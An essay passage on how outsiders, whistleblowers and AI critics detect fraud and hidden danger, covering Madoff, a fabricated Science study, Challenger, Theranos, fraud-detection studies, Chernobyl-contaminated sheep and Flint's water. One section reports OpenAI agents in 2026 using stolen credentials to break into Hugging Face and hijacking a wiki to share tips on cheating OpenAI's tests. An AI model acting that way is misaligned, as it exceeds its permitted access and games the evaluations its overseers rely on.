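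Markopolos spent the next few hours checking. A portfolio of large American shares has to move at least partly with the American stock market, and he would have accepted any correlation between 30% and 60%. Madoff's was 6%. The market had fallen in 28 of the 87 months, while Madoff had reported a loss in only three, which Markopolos compares to a baseball player with a batting average of .966. He then looked up the number of relevant options in the *Wall Street Journal* and found that the whole market had too few for Madoff to be doing what he said.

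Markopolos's analysis was very close to what a critic with only text could do. The returns were in a marketing document and the option figures were in a newspaper, and a current language model given both could do the calculations in a minute or two. Markopolos's experience with a similar product helped him see the problem quickly, but a model could learn some of the same things from textbooks by people with similar experience.

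Markopolos could tell from the figures that Madoff's description of his business was false, but not what Madoff was really doing. He had two hypotheses. Either the returns were fictional and Madoff was running a Ponzi scheme, or they were real and came from front-running, trading ahead of customers' orders to profit from the price changes those orders cause. Madoff owned a large brokerage, so he could see such orders coming. Markopolos calculated that front-running could have earned 30% to 60%, more than enough to pay the investors. Both frauds would have produced the same smooth monthly returns, and in 2000 and 2001 he did not have enough information to choose between them.

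Markopolos could later choose between front-running and a Ponzi scheme because he had more evidence. Casey and two others kept adding up how much money Madoff was managing, and the total became so large that Madoff's brokerage customers would have noticed if he had been front-running them. Some of this evidence came from marketing documents, but the team also questioned staff at the funds that fed money to Madoff, and one member, the journalist Michael Ocrant, interviewed Madoff at his office.

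### Why the SEC did not act

Markopolos sent his analysis to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investment firms, several times from May 2000 onwards. The 2005 version, titled "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud", listed about 30 warning signs and called a Ponzi scheme "highly likely". Madoff stayed in business until he confessed in December 2008. In the House Financial Services Committee's *Assessing the Madoff Ponzi Scheme and Regulatory Failures* (2009), Markopolos estimated that the fraud grew from $3–7 billion at the time of his first warning to $50 billion at the end.

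The SEC's inspector general, David Kotz, investigated why the agency had missed Madoff's fraud. Kotz (2009), in *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz*, counted six substantive complaints between 1992 and 2008 and found that staff had never checked Madoff's trades with an independent third party. Several private firms had looked at the same warning signs and decided not to invest. Their decision was easier than the SEC's because they could walk away on suspicion alone. The SEC needed evidence that would stand up in court, but suspicion was reason enough to seek it.

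Part of the explanation is that the staff did not understand the argument. Markopolos thought the enforcement director he met in Boston in 2000 understood none of it, and Kotz found that the relatively inexperienced team handling the 2005 complaint did not appreciate the significance of the analysis. The staff also distrusted Markopolos. Insurance Journal's *Documents Reveal How SEC Botched Madoff Securities Investigations* (2009) reports that one investigator admitted to "some qualms about a self identified independent fraud analyst". Time's *SEC Internal Review Cites Multiple Failures on Madoff* reports that a branch chief took an "instant dislike" to Markopolos and would not take the thick file he offered.

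Some staff suspected that he was after a reward. His covering email should have made them doubt this. In it, he pointed out that the reward applied only to insider-trading cases, which might include front-running, and he had ranked front-running as the less likely explanation.

SEC staff also believed they knew more than Markopolos did. *Resubmitted Madoff SEC Meeting* (Lamore and Nee, 2005) is an email exchange between two SEC employees. Peter Lamore, who had recently examined Madoff's firm on site, wrote that Markopolos was on "a fishing expedition" and lacked the detailed understanding of Madoff's operations that the SEC's own people had. John Nee agreed that a Ponzi scheme did not seem likely, although there was "still a little mystery as to what Madoff does".

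One piece of this supposed inside knowledge was that Madoff traded in Europe, which would explain why his trades did not show up in American markets. Morvillo Abramowitz's *Submission on Behalf of Meaghan Cheung*, a law firm's defence of the branch chief who ran the 2005 investigation, stresses how reasonable this seemed. Colleagues who had been inside the firm assured her team that the trades were real, and Madoff's largest client had no complaints. Her branch was also short of staff. The defence is partisan, but it explains how careful people could have set aside a good inference because they thought they had an observation that refuted it.

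Nobody at the SEC had observed any trades in Europe. Madoff said they took place there, but he would have said so whether or not they existed, so his claim should have barely changed the SEC's estimate of the probability of fraud. The same applies to paperwork he handled. In 1992 the SEC asked for records from the Depository Trust Company (DTC), an independent body that records who holds which securities, but it got them from Madoff. Kotz thinks there was an excellent chance that DTC's own copies would have exposed the fraud that year.

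Later SEC teams also had chances to uncover the fraud. One drafted a letter requesting independent trading data but never sent it, because the data would take too long to review. Another asked a financial institution about Madoff's trades and learned that his account had no activity in the period, but did not follow up. According to the ABA Journal, Madoff later said that when he gave the SEC his DTC account number in 2006, he "thought it was the end, game over."

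In the Senate Banking Committee's *Oversight of the Securities and Exchange Commission's Failure* (2010), Kotz says that enforcement staff immediately discounted Markopolos's complaint because he "wasn't an insider". Kotz asked them what more Markopolos could have provided, short of a confession from Madoff. An AI critic that sent the same analysis would not have been an insider either. Kotz agreed with the committee's chairman that a single phone call or letter to an independent body would have exposed the scheme, and a good analysis from any source was reason enough to call or write.

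(One famous case doesn't show how often outsiders catch frauds that insiders miss, a question for the next section.)

### The call to the survey firm

In the Madoff case, the outsider had finished most of the reasoning before anyone checked. Reasoning and checking were more mixed in 2015, when three political scientists exposed a fabricated study. Michael LaCour, a graduate student, and Donald Green had reported in *Science* that a 20-minute conversation with a gay canvasser made voters feel much more warmly towards gay people, and that the effect lasted over a year. The data supposedly came from 11,948 voters who rated their feelings several times on a "thermometer" from 0 to 100.

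*Irregularities in LaCour (2014)* (Broockman, Kalla and Aronow, 2015) includes a timeline of the discovery. David Broockman and Joshua Kalla admired LaCour's study and wanted to extend it. While planning their own version in early 2015, they noticed that the voters' answers were strangely stable from one survey to the next and that unusually many people had agreed to take part. They set their doubts aside and launched a pilot on 6 May. Far fewer people responded than LaCour had reported.

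On 15 May they contacted the survey firm they believed had done the work, hoping to learn how it had reached so many people. The firm had never heard of the project or employed anyone by the name they gave, and it said it could not have carried out many of the procedures in the paper.

Broockman and Kalla went back to the data the same day and found four irregularities. By the end of the next day, with suggestions from Green and help from Peter Aronow, they had eight. One involved how many people chose 50, the exact middle of a feeling thermometer, which is a common answer. In one group, 231 of 1,203 people chose it in the first survey, but only 34 of 1,039 did in the second. The number of people at exactly 0 rose from 1 to 38. Both changes make sense if somebody took one set of answers, added random numbers to make the next, and turned any negative results into zeros.

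They also found that the first set of answers had probably come from a 2012 national survey to which LaCour had access. The two sets of data were statistically indistinguishable, although he had supposedly recruited his voters in Los Angeles County. When they added random noise to the national data, the result closely matched one of his later surveys.

All this evidence had been in a public file since December 2014. An AI critic that received the file in January could have run the same tests in minutes and would probably have found the missing 50s before anyone spent money on a pilot. The match with the national survey took more searching, because that data wasn't generally available and the team found a copy among the files for an unrelated paper. But the copy was still in the record, so a critic with search tools could have found it too. Broockman and Kalla learned nothing about the missing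 50s from the phone call, but it gave them a reason to examine the data.

The call did provide evidence on a different question, which was whether the strange file had an innocent explanation. Broockman and colleagues considered whether LaCour had posted the wrong file, perhaps simulated data for a course. They recalculated one of the paper's main results from the file and got exactly the published figure, so the paper did rest on this data. No test on the file could establish what had happened at the survey firm, but people who worked there could say that they had never heard of the project. Their answer wasn't conclusive, since Broockman and Kalla might have called the wrong firm, but together with the irregularities it made an innocent explanation hard to believe.

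Within days, Green told the team that LaCour had admitted to falsely describing at least some of the data collection, and Green asked *Science* to retract the paper. Bartlett (2015) reports in *The Unraveling of Michael LaCour* that LaCour also admitted to claiming $793,000 in research grants that did not exist.

If LaCour had forged the data more carefully, keeping the cluster at 50 and varying the changes more realistically, the file might have looked just like the result of a real survey. In that case, statistical analysis could not have exposed the fraud, but the survey firm could still have reported that it knew nothing about the project.

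### Experiments with language models

*Connecting the Dots* (2024), by Johannes Treutlein and colleagues, tested whether language models can infer facts that their training text leaves out. The safety concern was that if a developer removes dangerous knowledge from the training data, a model might still piece it together from hints scattered over many documents.

In one of their five tasks, the researchers gave a city a code name and trained a model on statements about its distance from other cities. No statement gave the city's real name. Afterwards, the model could identify the city as Paris and use this to answer further questions, without writing out any reasoning first. In another task, models trained on only the results of individual coin flips could identify whether the coin was biased. In a third, models trained on pairs of input and output numbers could state the function that connected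 them.

The models were impressive because the hints never appeared together, but the training text did contain the answer, since distances to three well-chosen cities are enough to fix a point on a map. When a text contains less information, the problem is more like judging from a few flips whether a coin is biased. A coin that lands heads 7 times out of 10 might be biased, but a fair coin gives at least 7 heads in 10 flips about 17% of the time. No model, however advanced, can tell from those ten flips whether the coin is biased, while a thousand flips with the same share of heads would leave no real doubt.

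These were 2024 models, and AI's success in mathematics since then suggests that current models can follow much longer chains of reasoning. *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026) addresses reliability, which matters a great deal for an AI critic because a manager who reads the critic's conclusion usually can't see which hints it used or whether it used any.

### When a critic states a guess as an observation

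A language model can write "the operators have bypassed the valve" as easily as "the operators may have bypassed the valve". The first sentence reads like testimony, so if the critic only inferred it from the production log, the managers may give it far more weight than it deserves.

Suppose a manager has also read the log and mistakes the critic's sentence for a separate report as reliable as the worker's. The manager would then arrive at 86%, as in the last row of the table. The right answer is still 9%, because the critic's sentence came from the log. The error can grow if somebody copies the sentence into the minutes, since a second AI critic may later read the minutes and count them as more evidence.

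Out of 1,000 plants, 20 have a bypass. The suspicious log appears at 10 of these and at 98 of the others. A critic that announced a bypass every time the log appeared would be right 10 times and wrongly accuse the operators 98 times. If it requested inspections instead, inspectors would make 108 visits and find 10 bypasses, which is worth the money at the costs given earlier. The other 10 bypasses left no trace in the log, so a critic that has only the log can't distinguish those plants from hundreds of safe ones.

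People make this mistake too. The SEC's staff treated Madoff's story about Europe as something they knew from being inside his firm. Markopolos was more careful in his 2005 complaint, which ranked the two possible frauds by likelihood. Broockman and colleagues wrote that no single irregularity was definitive, and listed what they had been unable to check. An AI critic at the chemical plant could likewise write that the log has no interruptions for three months, that this is about five times more likely if there is a bypass, and that somebody should go and look at the valve.

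## What have whistleblowers revealed that outsiders could not have found?

Harry Markopolos detected Bernard Madoff's fraud from outside the firm. Two large studies indicate how common such outside detection is by counting who brings fraud to light. In both, whistleblowers (insiders who report wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it) reveal a substantial share of the fraud, but well under half.

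### Who brings fraud to light?

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) studied 216 alleged frauds at American companies with more than $750 million in assets between 1996 and 2004. The researchers started with shareholder lawsuits, removed those that looked frivolous, and read about 800 news articles per case to find whose actions first brought the alleged fraud to light. In 64 cases, it was the company's own management or board. The table covers the other 152. Its first column of figures counts every fraud equally, and the second gives more weight to frauds that led to larger fines and settlements.

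| Who revealed the fraud | Share of cases | Share weighted by size |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 17.1% | 16.8% |
| Short sellers (investors who profit if a share price falls) | 14.5% | 13.9% |
| Financial analysts | 13.8% | 15.9% |
| Media | 13.2% | 23.5% |
| Industry regulators and other agencies | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Auditors | 10.5% | 7.4% |
| The SEC | 6.6% | 5.7% |
| Clients and competitors | 4.6% | 1.8% |
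| Shareholders | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| Law firms | 3.3% | 2.3% |

Employees revealed more of these frauds than any other group, but still only about one in six. When the frauds are weighted by size, journalists rank above employees. Under this method, the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* counts as the whistleblower at the energy company Enron, not Sherron Watkins, the insider the media called the whistleblower. Some journalists may have received secret tips from employees, which would make the employees' share too low.

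Dyck and colleagues measured the role of access by tracing where each kind of fraud detector got its information. Only employees and auditors got most of theirs from private sources inside the company. This access made a group 15 percentage points more likely to be the one that revealed a given fraud. Dyck and colleagues cite Hayek to explain that employees learn relevant facts in the course of their ordinary work, while short sellers have to search for them in financial reports. But the effect was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero when they gave larger frauds more weight. They argue that the difficulty of finding information matters in smaller cases but not when the stakes are high.

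Many employees who have the facts keep quiet. In health care, people who report fraud against the government can often collect 15% to 30% of the money it recovers. Employees revealed 41% of the frauds in health care, compared with 14% in other industries. Health-care workers are unlikely to see three times as much fraud as everyone else, so the reward seems to lead people to report fraud they would otherwise keep to themselves. Without a reward, people who speak up mostly suffer for it. Of the employees whose names became public, 82% said their employer had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their job.

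Motive also mattered for auditors. They revealed 6% of the externally detected frauds before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 and related reforms, and 24% afterwards. They could read the companies' books in both periods, but after the reforms they faced more liability and had to do more checking.

*Occupational Fraud 2026*, a report by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, covers 2,402 cases that the association's members investigated. Tips led to the detection of 43% of them, nearly three times as many as internal audit, the next most common method. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, so their tips exposed roughly a quarter of all the cases. Customers supplied 21% of the tips and vendors 11%. Automated monitoring of transactions and data detected 3% of the frauds.

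That 3% is a poor guide to what an AI critic could do now. The investigations took place between January 2024 and September 2025, models have improved a great deal since, and the figure includes victims that had no automated monitoring. The frauds that such monitoring caught had typically lasted seven months, compared with twelve for those exposed by tips. But the culprits tampered with the material that a machine would read. They created false paper documents in 39% of cases and false electronic ones in 28%, and only 11% of the frauds involved no concealment.

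The two studies give employees different shares partly because they cover different crimes. Dyck and colleagues studied companies that had allegedly misled their shareholders, and the median case cost $34 million in fines and settlements. Journalists, analysts and short sellers have good reason to investigate cases that large. ACFE studied people who stole from their employers or abused their positions, with a median loss of $104,000. Journalists have little reason to look for a clerk who approves false invoices, but a coworker may notice.

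The two studies also measure detection at different points. The ACFE asks how the fraud first came to light, which usually happens inside the organisation, while Dyck and colleagues ask how it reached the public. If an employee warns the board and the board quietly fixes the problem, the case can appear in the ACFE's study but not in Dyck and colleagues'.

### Frauds that nobody detects

Both studies count only detected fraud, so they omit any case in which the only witness stayed silent and nobody else noticed. They can't show how often employees know about a fraud, or how many hidden frauds a determined outsider could have found.

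In a later study, *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) estimated how much fraud stays hidden. They used the fall of Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that audited about a fifth of large listed American companies. When Enron, one of Andersen's clients, collapsed in late 2001, suspicion fell on all of Andersen's other clients. Those companies had to find new auditors, who had strong reasons to check the old accounts, and journalists and short sellers looked for further scandals.

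Suppose that a fraction f of companies were committing fraud before the collapse, and that this fraction was the same whoever audited them. Let d be the chance that a fraud comes to light in normal times, and s the chance under the extra scrutiny. Nobody can observe f, d or s directly, but anyone can count the frauds that came to light. Those make up fd of the ordinary companies and fs of Andersen's former clients. Dividing one by the other removes the unknown f:

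fd / fs = d / s.

Since s can't be more than 1, the true detection rate d can't be more than this ratio. The best estimate of the ratio is 0.33, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 0.45, so at most about a third of corporate frauds come to light in normal times. The estimate varies with the definition of fraud, from 0.29 for frauds that auditors detect to 0.52 for SEC enforcement actions over a company's accounts.

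The calculation fails if Andersen's clients were more dishonest than other companies to begin with. Despite Andersen's reputation, a study that matched its clients with similar companies found that the clients had not corrected their accounts more often. The calculation also includes only frauds that began before the collapse, so the scrutiny that followed could not have deterred anyone from starting them.

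This is encouraging for the use of AI critics. The extra frauds surfaced because people looked harder at companies they could have examined earlier, so at least some of those frauds must have left traces. An AI critic with access to the books could examine every company every year as closely as a suspicious new auditor examined Andersen's old clients. But the method doesn't estimate how many frauds stayed hidden even under that scrutiny, and those are the frauds most likely to need a witness to expose them.

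### The O-rings on Challenger

Whether outsiders could have learned what the insiders knew depends on what the public record contained, what the insiders saw and whether anyone wrote it down. A count of cases doesn't show any of this. If someone did write down what the insiders saw, an AI critic with access to the internal files might have found it too.

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets. Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, sealed these joints with rubber O-rings. The rings stiffen in the cold and close gaps too slowly.

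A critic using public sources could have pointed out that rubber stiffens in the cold and that forecasters expected a freezing night in Florida, but this would have been one sensible worry among hundreds. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Thiokol, had a much better reason to worry because he had examined the used boosters after a cold launch in January 1985. He found blackened grease between the two O-rings of a joint, which meant that hot gas had got past the first ring.

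In a July 1985 memo, Boisjoly warned Thiokol's management that a failed joint could cause "a catastrophe of the highest order". Internal files also contained the joint temperatures and O-ring damage for earlier flights. The presidential commission that investigated the accident compared the two and found heat damage on all four flights with joints at 63°F or colder, but on only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or warmer.

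On the night before the Challenger launch, Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting until the booster joints were at least 53°F, the joint temperature on the coldest earlier flight. The link between cold and leaks looked weak because the engineers had left flights without joint damage out of their comparison, and one warm flight had also leaked. NASA officials challenged the recommendation, and Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers.

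An AI critic with these files would almost certainly have found the memo and would probably have compared all the flights. It might well have argued the engineers' case better than they did. Boisjoly had also seen evidence that the comparison leaves out. The soot from the cold flight was far blacker than the soot from the warm one, which suggested a worse leak. He couldn't quantify his concern when NASA asked him to, but he had photographs, which a current model could also have examined.

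The argument on the night before the launch was harder to reconstruct from documents. The last document Thiokol sent NASA that evening recommended launching, so anyone who read only that page would have thought the company was satisfied. The commission learned of the engineers' objections when Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, spoke up at a closed hearing.

### Failed quality checks at Theranos

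Theranos, which Elizabeth Holmes founded in 2003, said it could run a wide range of medical tests on a few drops of blood from a finger. By 2014 investors valued it at about $9 billion. It had published almost no evidence in scientific journals, and some medical researchers pointed this out publicly. A text-only critic could have made the same good objection. But the missing publications were weak evidence of fraud, because a company with a working device and valuable trade secrets might also have published nothing.

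Erika Cheung and Tyler Shultz, two recent graduates who worked at Theranos, saw the company's own machines repeatedly fail quality checks. In these checks, a laboratory runs samples with known results, and it is supposed to stop testing patients if the machine's reading is too far off. Cheung and Shultz also saw staff discard inconvenient readings as outliers. Meanwhile, Theranos ran many of its patients' tests on ordinary commercial machines, and customers had no way of knowing this.

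Much of this was in the laboratory's records. Shultz wrote to Holmes about it in 2014, and the company's president, Ramesh Balwani, replied scathingly. An AI critic with full access to the quality-control data would have found the failures within minutes, unless someone had already removed the bad readings. Getting that access was difficult because the company decided what visitors could see. When a state inspector came in 2013, Theranos showed the laboratory with the commercial machines and kept its own devices out of sight.

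The company lost this control after Shultz and other former employees talked to John Carreyrou, a reporter at the *Wall Street Journal*, and Cheung wrote to the federal agency that oversees laboratories. Federal inspectors visited in the autumn of 2015. In January 2016 the agency told Theranos that its practices posed "immediate jeopardy to patient health and safety". Prosecutors later obtained a complete copy of the laboratory's database of test results, but they could not open it because it was encrypted.

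Outsiders could find out that Theranos's results were unreliable by buying a test from Theranos and another from an established laboratory on the same day, then comparing the results. Carreyrou did this with his own blood. Researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai did it with 60 healthy volunteers in 2015, and found that Theranos reported abnormal values more often than the established laboratories did. These comparisons could not show that the company had known its results were unreliable.

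### OpenAI's agents in 2026

In 2026, OpenAI's AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, repeatedly entered or misused other organisations' systems during training and testing. In the best-known incident, in July, a group of agents used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs the events from a talk by OpenAI. After an internal investigation, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials. Hugging Face had already revoked them because of the attack, which is how OpenAI learned that its own agents were responsible.

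Outside researchers uncovered another incident when they found more than 15,000 edits that OpenAI's agents had left on DseWiki, a German programming wiki, between May and June. The edits went undetected until late August, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say*. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* that the agents had turned the site into a message board where they shared tips on cheating in OpenAI's tests. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters published the story.

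The edits were on a public website, so a text-only critic with a search tool could have read all of them without a whistleblower, if it had some reason to look at a largely dormant wiki. But the edits could not show what people at OpenAI knew. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known about the incident for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had pressured employees, and it did not say when it had found out. A later article, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026), says that the company had reportedly known for months.

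OpenAI then began to publish other incidents itself. It released the first six under a new disclosure framework in September, Forlini (2026) reports in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*. In early October its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that more would follow but that none was as severe as those already public, according to Constantin (2026) in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will disclose more incidents of rogue AI models*.

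OpenAI disclosed four more incidents on 16 October, involving financial, medical and government data. It rated two of these "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. About two weeks earlier, the company announced that it had alerted more than 100 outside organisations to misaligned activity by its agents. The activity included a second case in which the agents targeted the Australian government, as Nolan reports.

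An AI critic with access to OpenAI's logs would have had a good chance of finding these incidents early, because an agent's commands and messages are text. It could also have read the agents' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. But Nolan reports that OpenAI's evaluations of its newer model, Astra, found a substantial decline in how much the chain of thought can reveal about possible misbehaviour.

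Outsiders had neither the logs nor the reasoning, and asking for information did not always help. After the Hugging Face attack, two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, wrote to ask OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan says the company refused to answer.

### Three dismissals

On 1 October 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had parted ways with three people who worked on safety: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI said its investigation had confirmed that they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". A source who spoke to Bloomberg alleged that they had given company details, including some about how OpenAI builds its systems, to an outside group that tests AI models (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI cuts ties with three staff over sensitive information*).

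The three published a four-page letter on 8 October, and each also gave an individual account, which Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and that OpenAI had asked to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He says OpenAI told him orally that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang says the company's stated reason for dismissing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. She says OpenAI had given her this access for recruiting and that she had asked the IT department to remove it.

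Balesni had worked on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring and, according to the letter, removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes the company dismissed all three researchers for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company did not describe the specific violations.

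Alex Turner, Amber Scorah and Karl Koch, advocates who help AI whistleblowers speak out, took the researchers' side in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), a commentary published in Fortune on 12 October. They accuse OpenAI of promising to share information with outside evaluators and then dismissing people for allegedly doing so. They say Wang opened the executive's email by accident and reported it within minutes. They also say OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack only after Hugging Face had announced it, which fits Willison's timeline.

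Outsiders cannot settle the dispute from these statements. An AI critic could point out that Korbak describes a specific conversation while OpenAI does not specify a breach, but OpenAI may have legal or security reasons for saying little. With the investigation file and Korbak's messages to METR, a critic could check much more. If OpenAI gave its reason only in conversation, as Korbak says, even those records might not contain it, and the evidence would be the testimony of the people who were present.

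It is also unclear whether any of the three was a whistleblower. They say they were doing their jobs, and no one has published what they shared. Even so, the dismissals could affect what other employees are willing to report. According to the letter, communications about the dismissals have made current staff "afraid to speak."

### Which disclosures does the law protect?

Outsiders learn about incidents like these if the company or somebody inside it reports them. American law did not require OpenAI to disclose the wiki incident. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, told Fortune that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States would not cover such events. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents within 15 days, or two days for the most severe. The European Commission said it had received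 a report about the wiki but did not say when.

Employees who report such things have patchy legal protection. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, whom Nolan quotes, says that California law generally protects whistleblowers who go to the government, law enforcement or someone within their own company, but does not protect those who go to the press or a private group. As far as he knows, no law protects disclosures to outside AI safety organisations, and he thinks that probably none should. One reason to agree is that a company's secrets may have nothing to do with safety, and a private group has no public duty to protect them. On the other hand, outside evaluators may be the only people who both understand the danger and have time to investigate it.

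Many whistleblower laws also cover only reports of lawbreaking, which leaves out dangers that are still legal. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained about this in an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that the risks that worried them were not yet illegal and that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, which backed down after press coverage.

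Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, which argues for stronger protection, illustrate the legal gap with a hypothetical based on the Hugging Face attack. (Koch also co-wrote the Fortune commentary.) Suppose an employee had realized beforehand that the model might break out of its test environment, and had warned a government body. It is unclear whether any law would have protected them. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers warnings of a "substantial and specific" danger, but only from government employees. Private-sector laws generally apply to particular kinds of wrongdoing, and most state laws apply only to breaches of the law.

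California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some warnings about AI dangers that don't involve a breach of the law, but only if the danger is catastrophic, meaning more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. An employee who has seen one agent misbehave in one test may struggle to argue that the danger is that great, even if the same fault could later cause a disaster.

Proposals in Congress would set a lower threshold for protection. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect AI employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if no one has broken a law. Employees would need only a reasonable belief that the danger was real. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment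 to the annual defence bill. A broader draft, the Great American AI Act, also has whistleblower provisions. All were still proposals when Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August 2026.

Outsiders could find the agents' edits to the German wiki on their own, but only insiders could reveal that colleagues had known about them for weeks. The employees who spoke to Reuters had little legal protection. The agents had cheated in tests and defaced a website, which is far below the legal threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The employees also went to a news agency instead of a regulator, and according to Bullock, California law does not protect disclosures made that way.

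## What do affected communities and victims know that official records miss?

The laboratory data at Theranos supported the employees who complained, so anyone with access to the files could see that they were right. But when people complain to a public authority or a large company, the official documents often contradict them. An AI critic that trusts those documents could write a fluent, well-referenced argument against people who are telling the truth.

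Officials made arguments of that kind, without AI, to sheep farmers in northern England, to residents of Flint, Michigan, and to the people who ran Britain's local post offices.

### Three weeks in Cumbria

After the Chernobyl accident in Soviet Ukraine in April 1986, thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium onto hills in Britain. The British government at first said there was no risk to health. On 20 June it banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in parts of Cumbria, in north-west England, and North Wales, and said the ban would last three weeks.

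*The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK* (Nisbet, 2026) explains where the three weeks came from. Lamb from the Cumbrian hills had measured 1,500 becquerels of caesium per kilogram (a becquerel is one radioactive decay per second), against a limit of 1,000. Lambs excrete caesium, halving its concentration about every 12 days, so one that starts at 1,500 should be down to about 450 after three weeks.

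The calculation works only if the lamb stops eating caesium. Government scientists assumed it would, because clay binds caesium and keeps it out of new grass. But the hills have acid, peaty soil, in which caesium stays mobile, so the grass kept taking it up and the sheep kept eating it. *Ecological lessons from the Chernobyl accident* (Bell and Shaw, 2005) traces the mistake to studies and advice based on lowland farm soils.

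In July the government extended the ban indefinitely. *The Removal of Post-Chernobyl Sheep Controls* (Wearne, 2012) reports that restrictions initially covered 9,800 farms and more than four million sheep across the United Kingdom. In March 2012 they still applied to 327 farms in North Wales and eight in Cumbria. The last controls ended that June, after 26 years.

*Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992), by the sociologist Brian Wynne, draws on long interviews with the Cumbrian farmers. The farmers knew a great deal about sheep, though no more than the scientists about how caesium behaves in peat. To test whether a mineral called bentonite would lock up the caesium, the scientists spread it on plots of hillside and fenced sheep in. The farmers warned that these sheep were used to roaming open hills and would lose condition behind a fence, ruining the experiment. The scientists went ahead,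 then quietly abandoned the trial for the reason the farmers had given.

Officials also advised farmers to keep lambs on the cleaner valley grass for longer. Hill farms have so little valley grass that, as one farmer put it, the extra lambs would have reduced it to a desert in days. Another official expected contamination to fall once the sheep were eating imported fodder such as straw, but the farmers had never known a sheep to eat straw. Families passed this expertise on by word of mouth and by working together, and nobody had written it down.

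The farmers also saw how officials produced the measurements. One described a day when 13 or 14 of his sheep failed the radiation test. The man with the counter tested them again, and this time only three failed. The farmer pointed out that sheep jump about while someone tries to hold a counter against them. Anyone who read only the final count would have had no reason to doubt it.

An AI critic that read only the ministry's papers in June 1986 would probably have approved the three-week estimate, since the measurements were real and the arithmetic was right. With the wider scientific literature and a soil map, it would have had a good chance of catching the error about the soil. D. A. Barber had published a paper in *Nature* in 1964 on how organic matter in soil affects the entry of caesium into plants, and some ecologists told Wynne's team that they had warned the government at the time.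 So the soil mistake was largely a failure to connect things that people had already written down. But the critic could not have learned from reading how much grass was left in a particular valley.

### The water in Flint

In April 2014 the city of Flint switched from treated lake water bought from Detroit to water from the Flint River. Detroit's water contained orthophosphate, a chemical that helps form a protective layer inside pipes and keeps lead out of the water. Flint did not add any to the river water. Residents soon complained that their water was brown, smelled bad and gave them rashes. That October, General Motors stopped using the water at its engine plant because it was corroding parts. Officials kept telling residents that the water met federal standards.

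LeeAnne Walters, who lived in Flint, showed officials a video of the rash that covered her child's body after a bath. On 18 February 2015 the city tested her kitchen tap and found 104 micrograms of lead per litre. The federal action level, above which a water system may have to act, is 15. Flint Water Study's *Timeline of Events* (2015) records that someone had run the tap for three to four minutes the night before and that the house's iron filter was in place, both of which tend to lower the reading. A second city test found 397.

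State officials told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that the lead came from Walters's own plumbing. In an email that April, which a congressional committee later published, EPA regulations manager Miguel Del Toral (2016) wrote that, according to Walters, the city's water director was telling other residents the same thing. Del Toral went to look at the house. *High Lead Levels in Flint, Michigan* (Del Toral, 2015) reports that the pipes inside were plastic, as Walters had said. The lead was coming from a lead pipe outside, which ran from the water main towards the house.

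Researchers at Virginia Tech analysed 30 more samples taken from her tap on 28 April. Flint Water Study's *Hazardous Waste Levels of Lead Found in a Flint Household's Water* (2015) gives an average of 2,429 micrograms per litre and a maximum of 13,200. The EPA classes waste as hazardous at 5,000. The water had been shut off for most of that month, which may have raised the readings, although the researchers ran the tap for 25 minutes the evening before sampling.

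One house could have been an exception, and the city's own survey suggested that it was. The federal rule allows no more than a tenth of samples to exceed 15 parts per billion of lead, so officials look at the 90th percentile. Flint reported 6 for 2014 and 11 for 2015, both within the limit.

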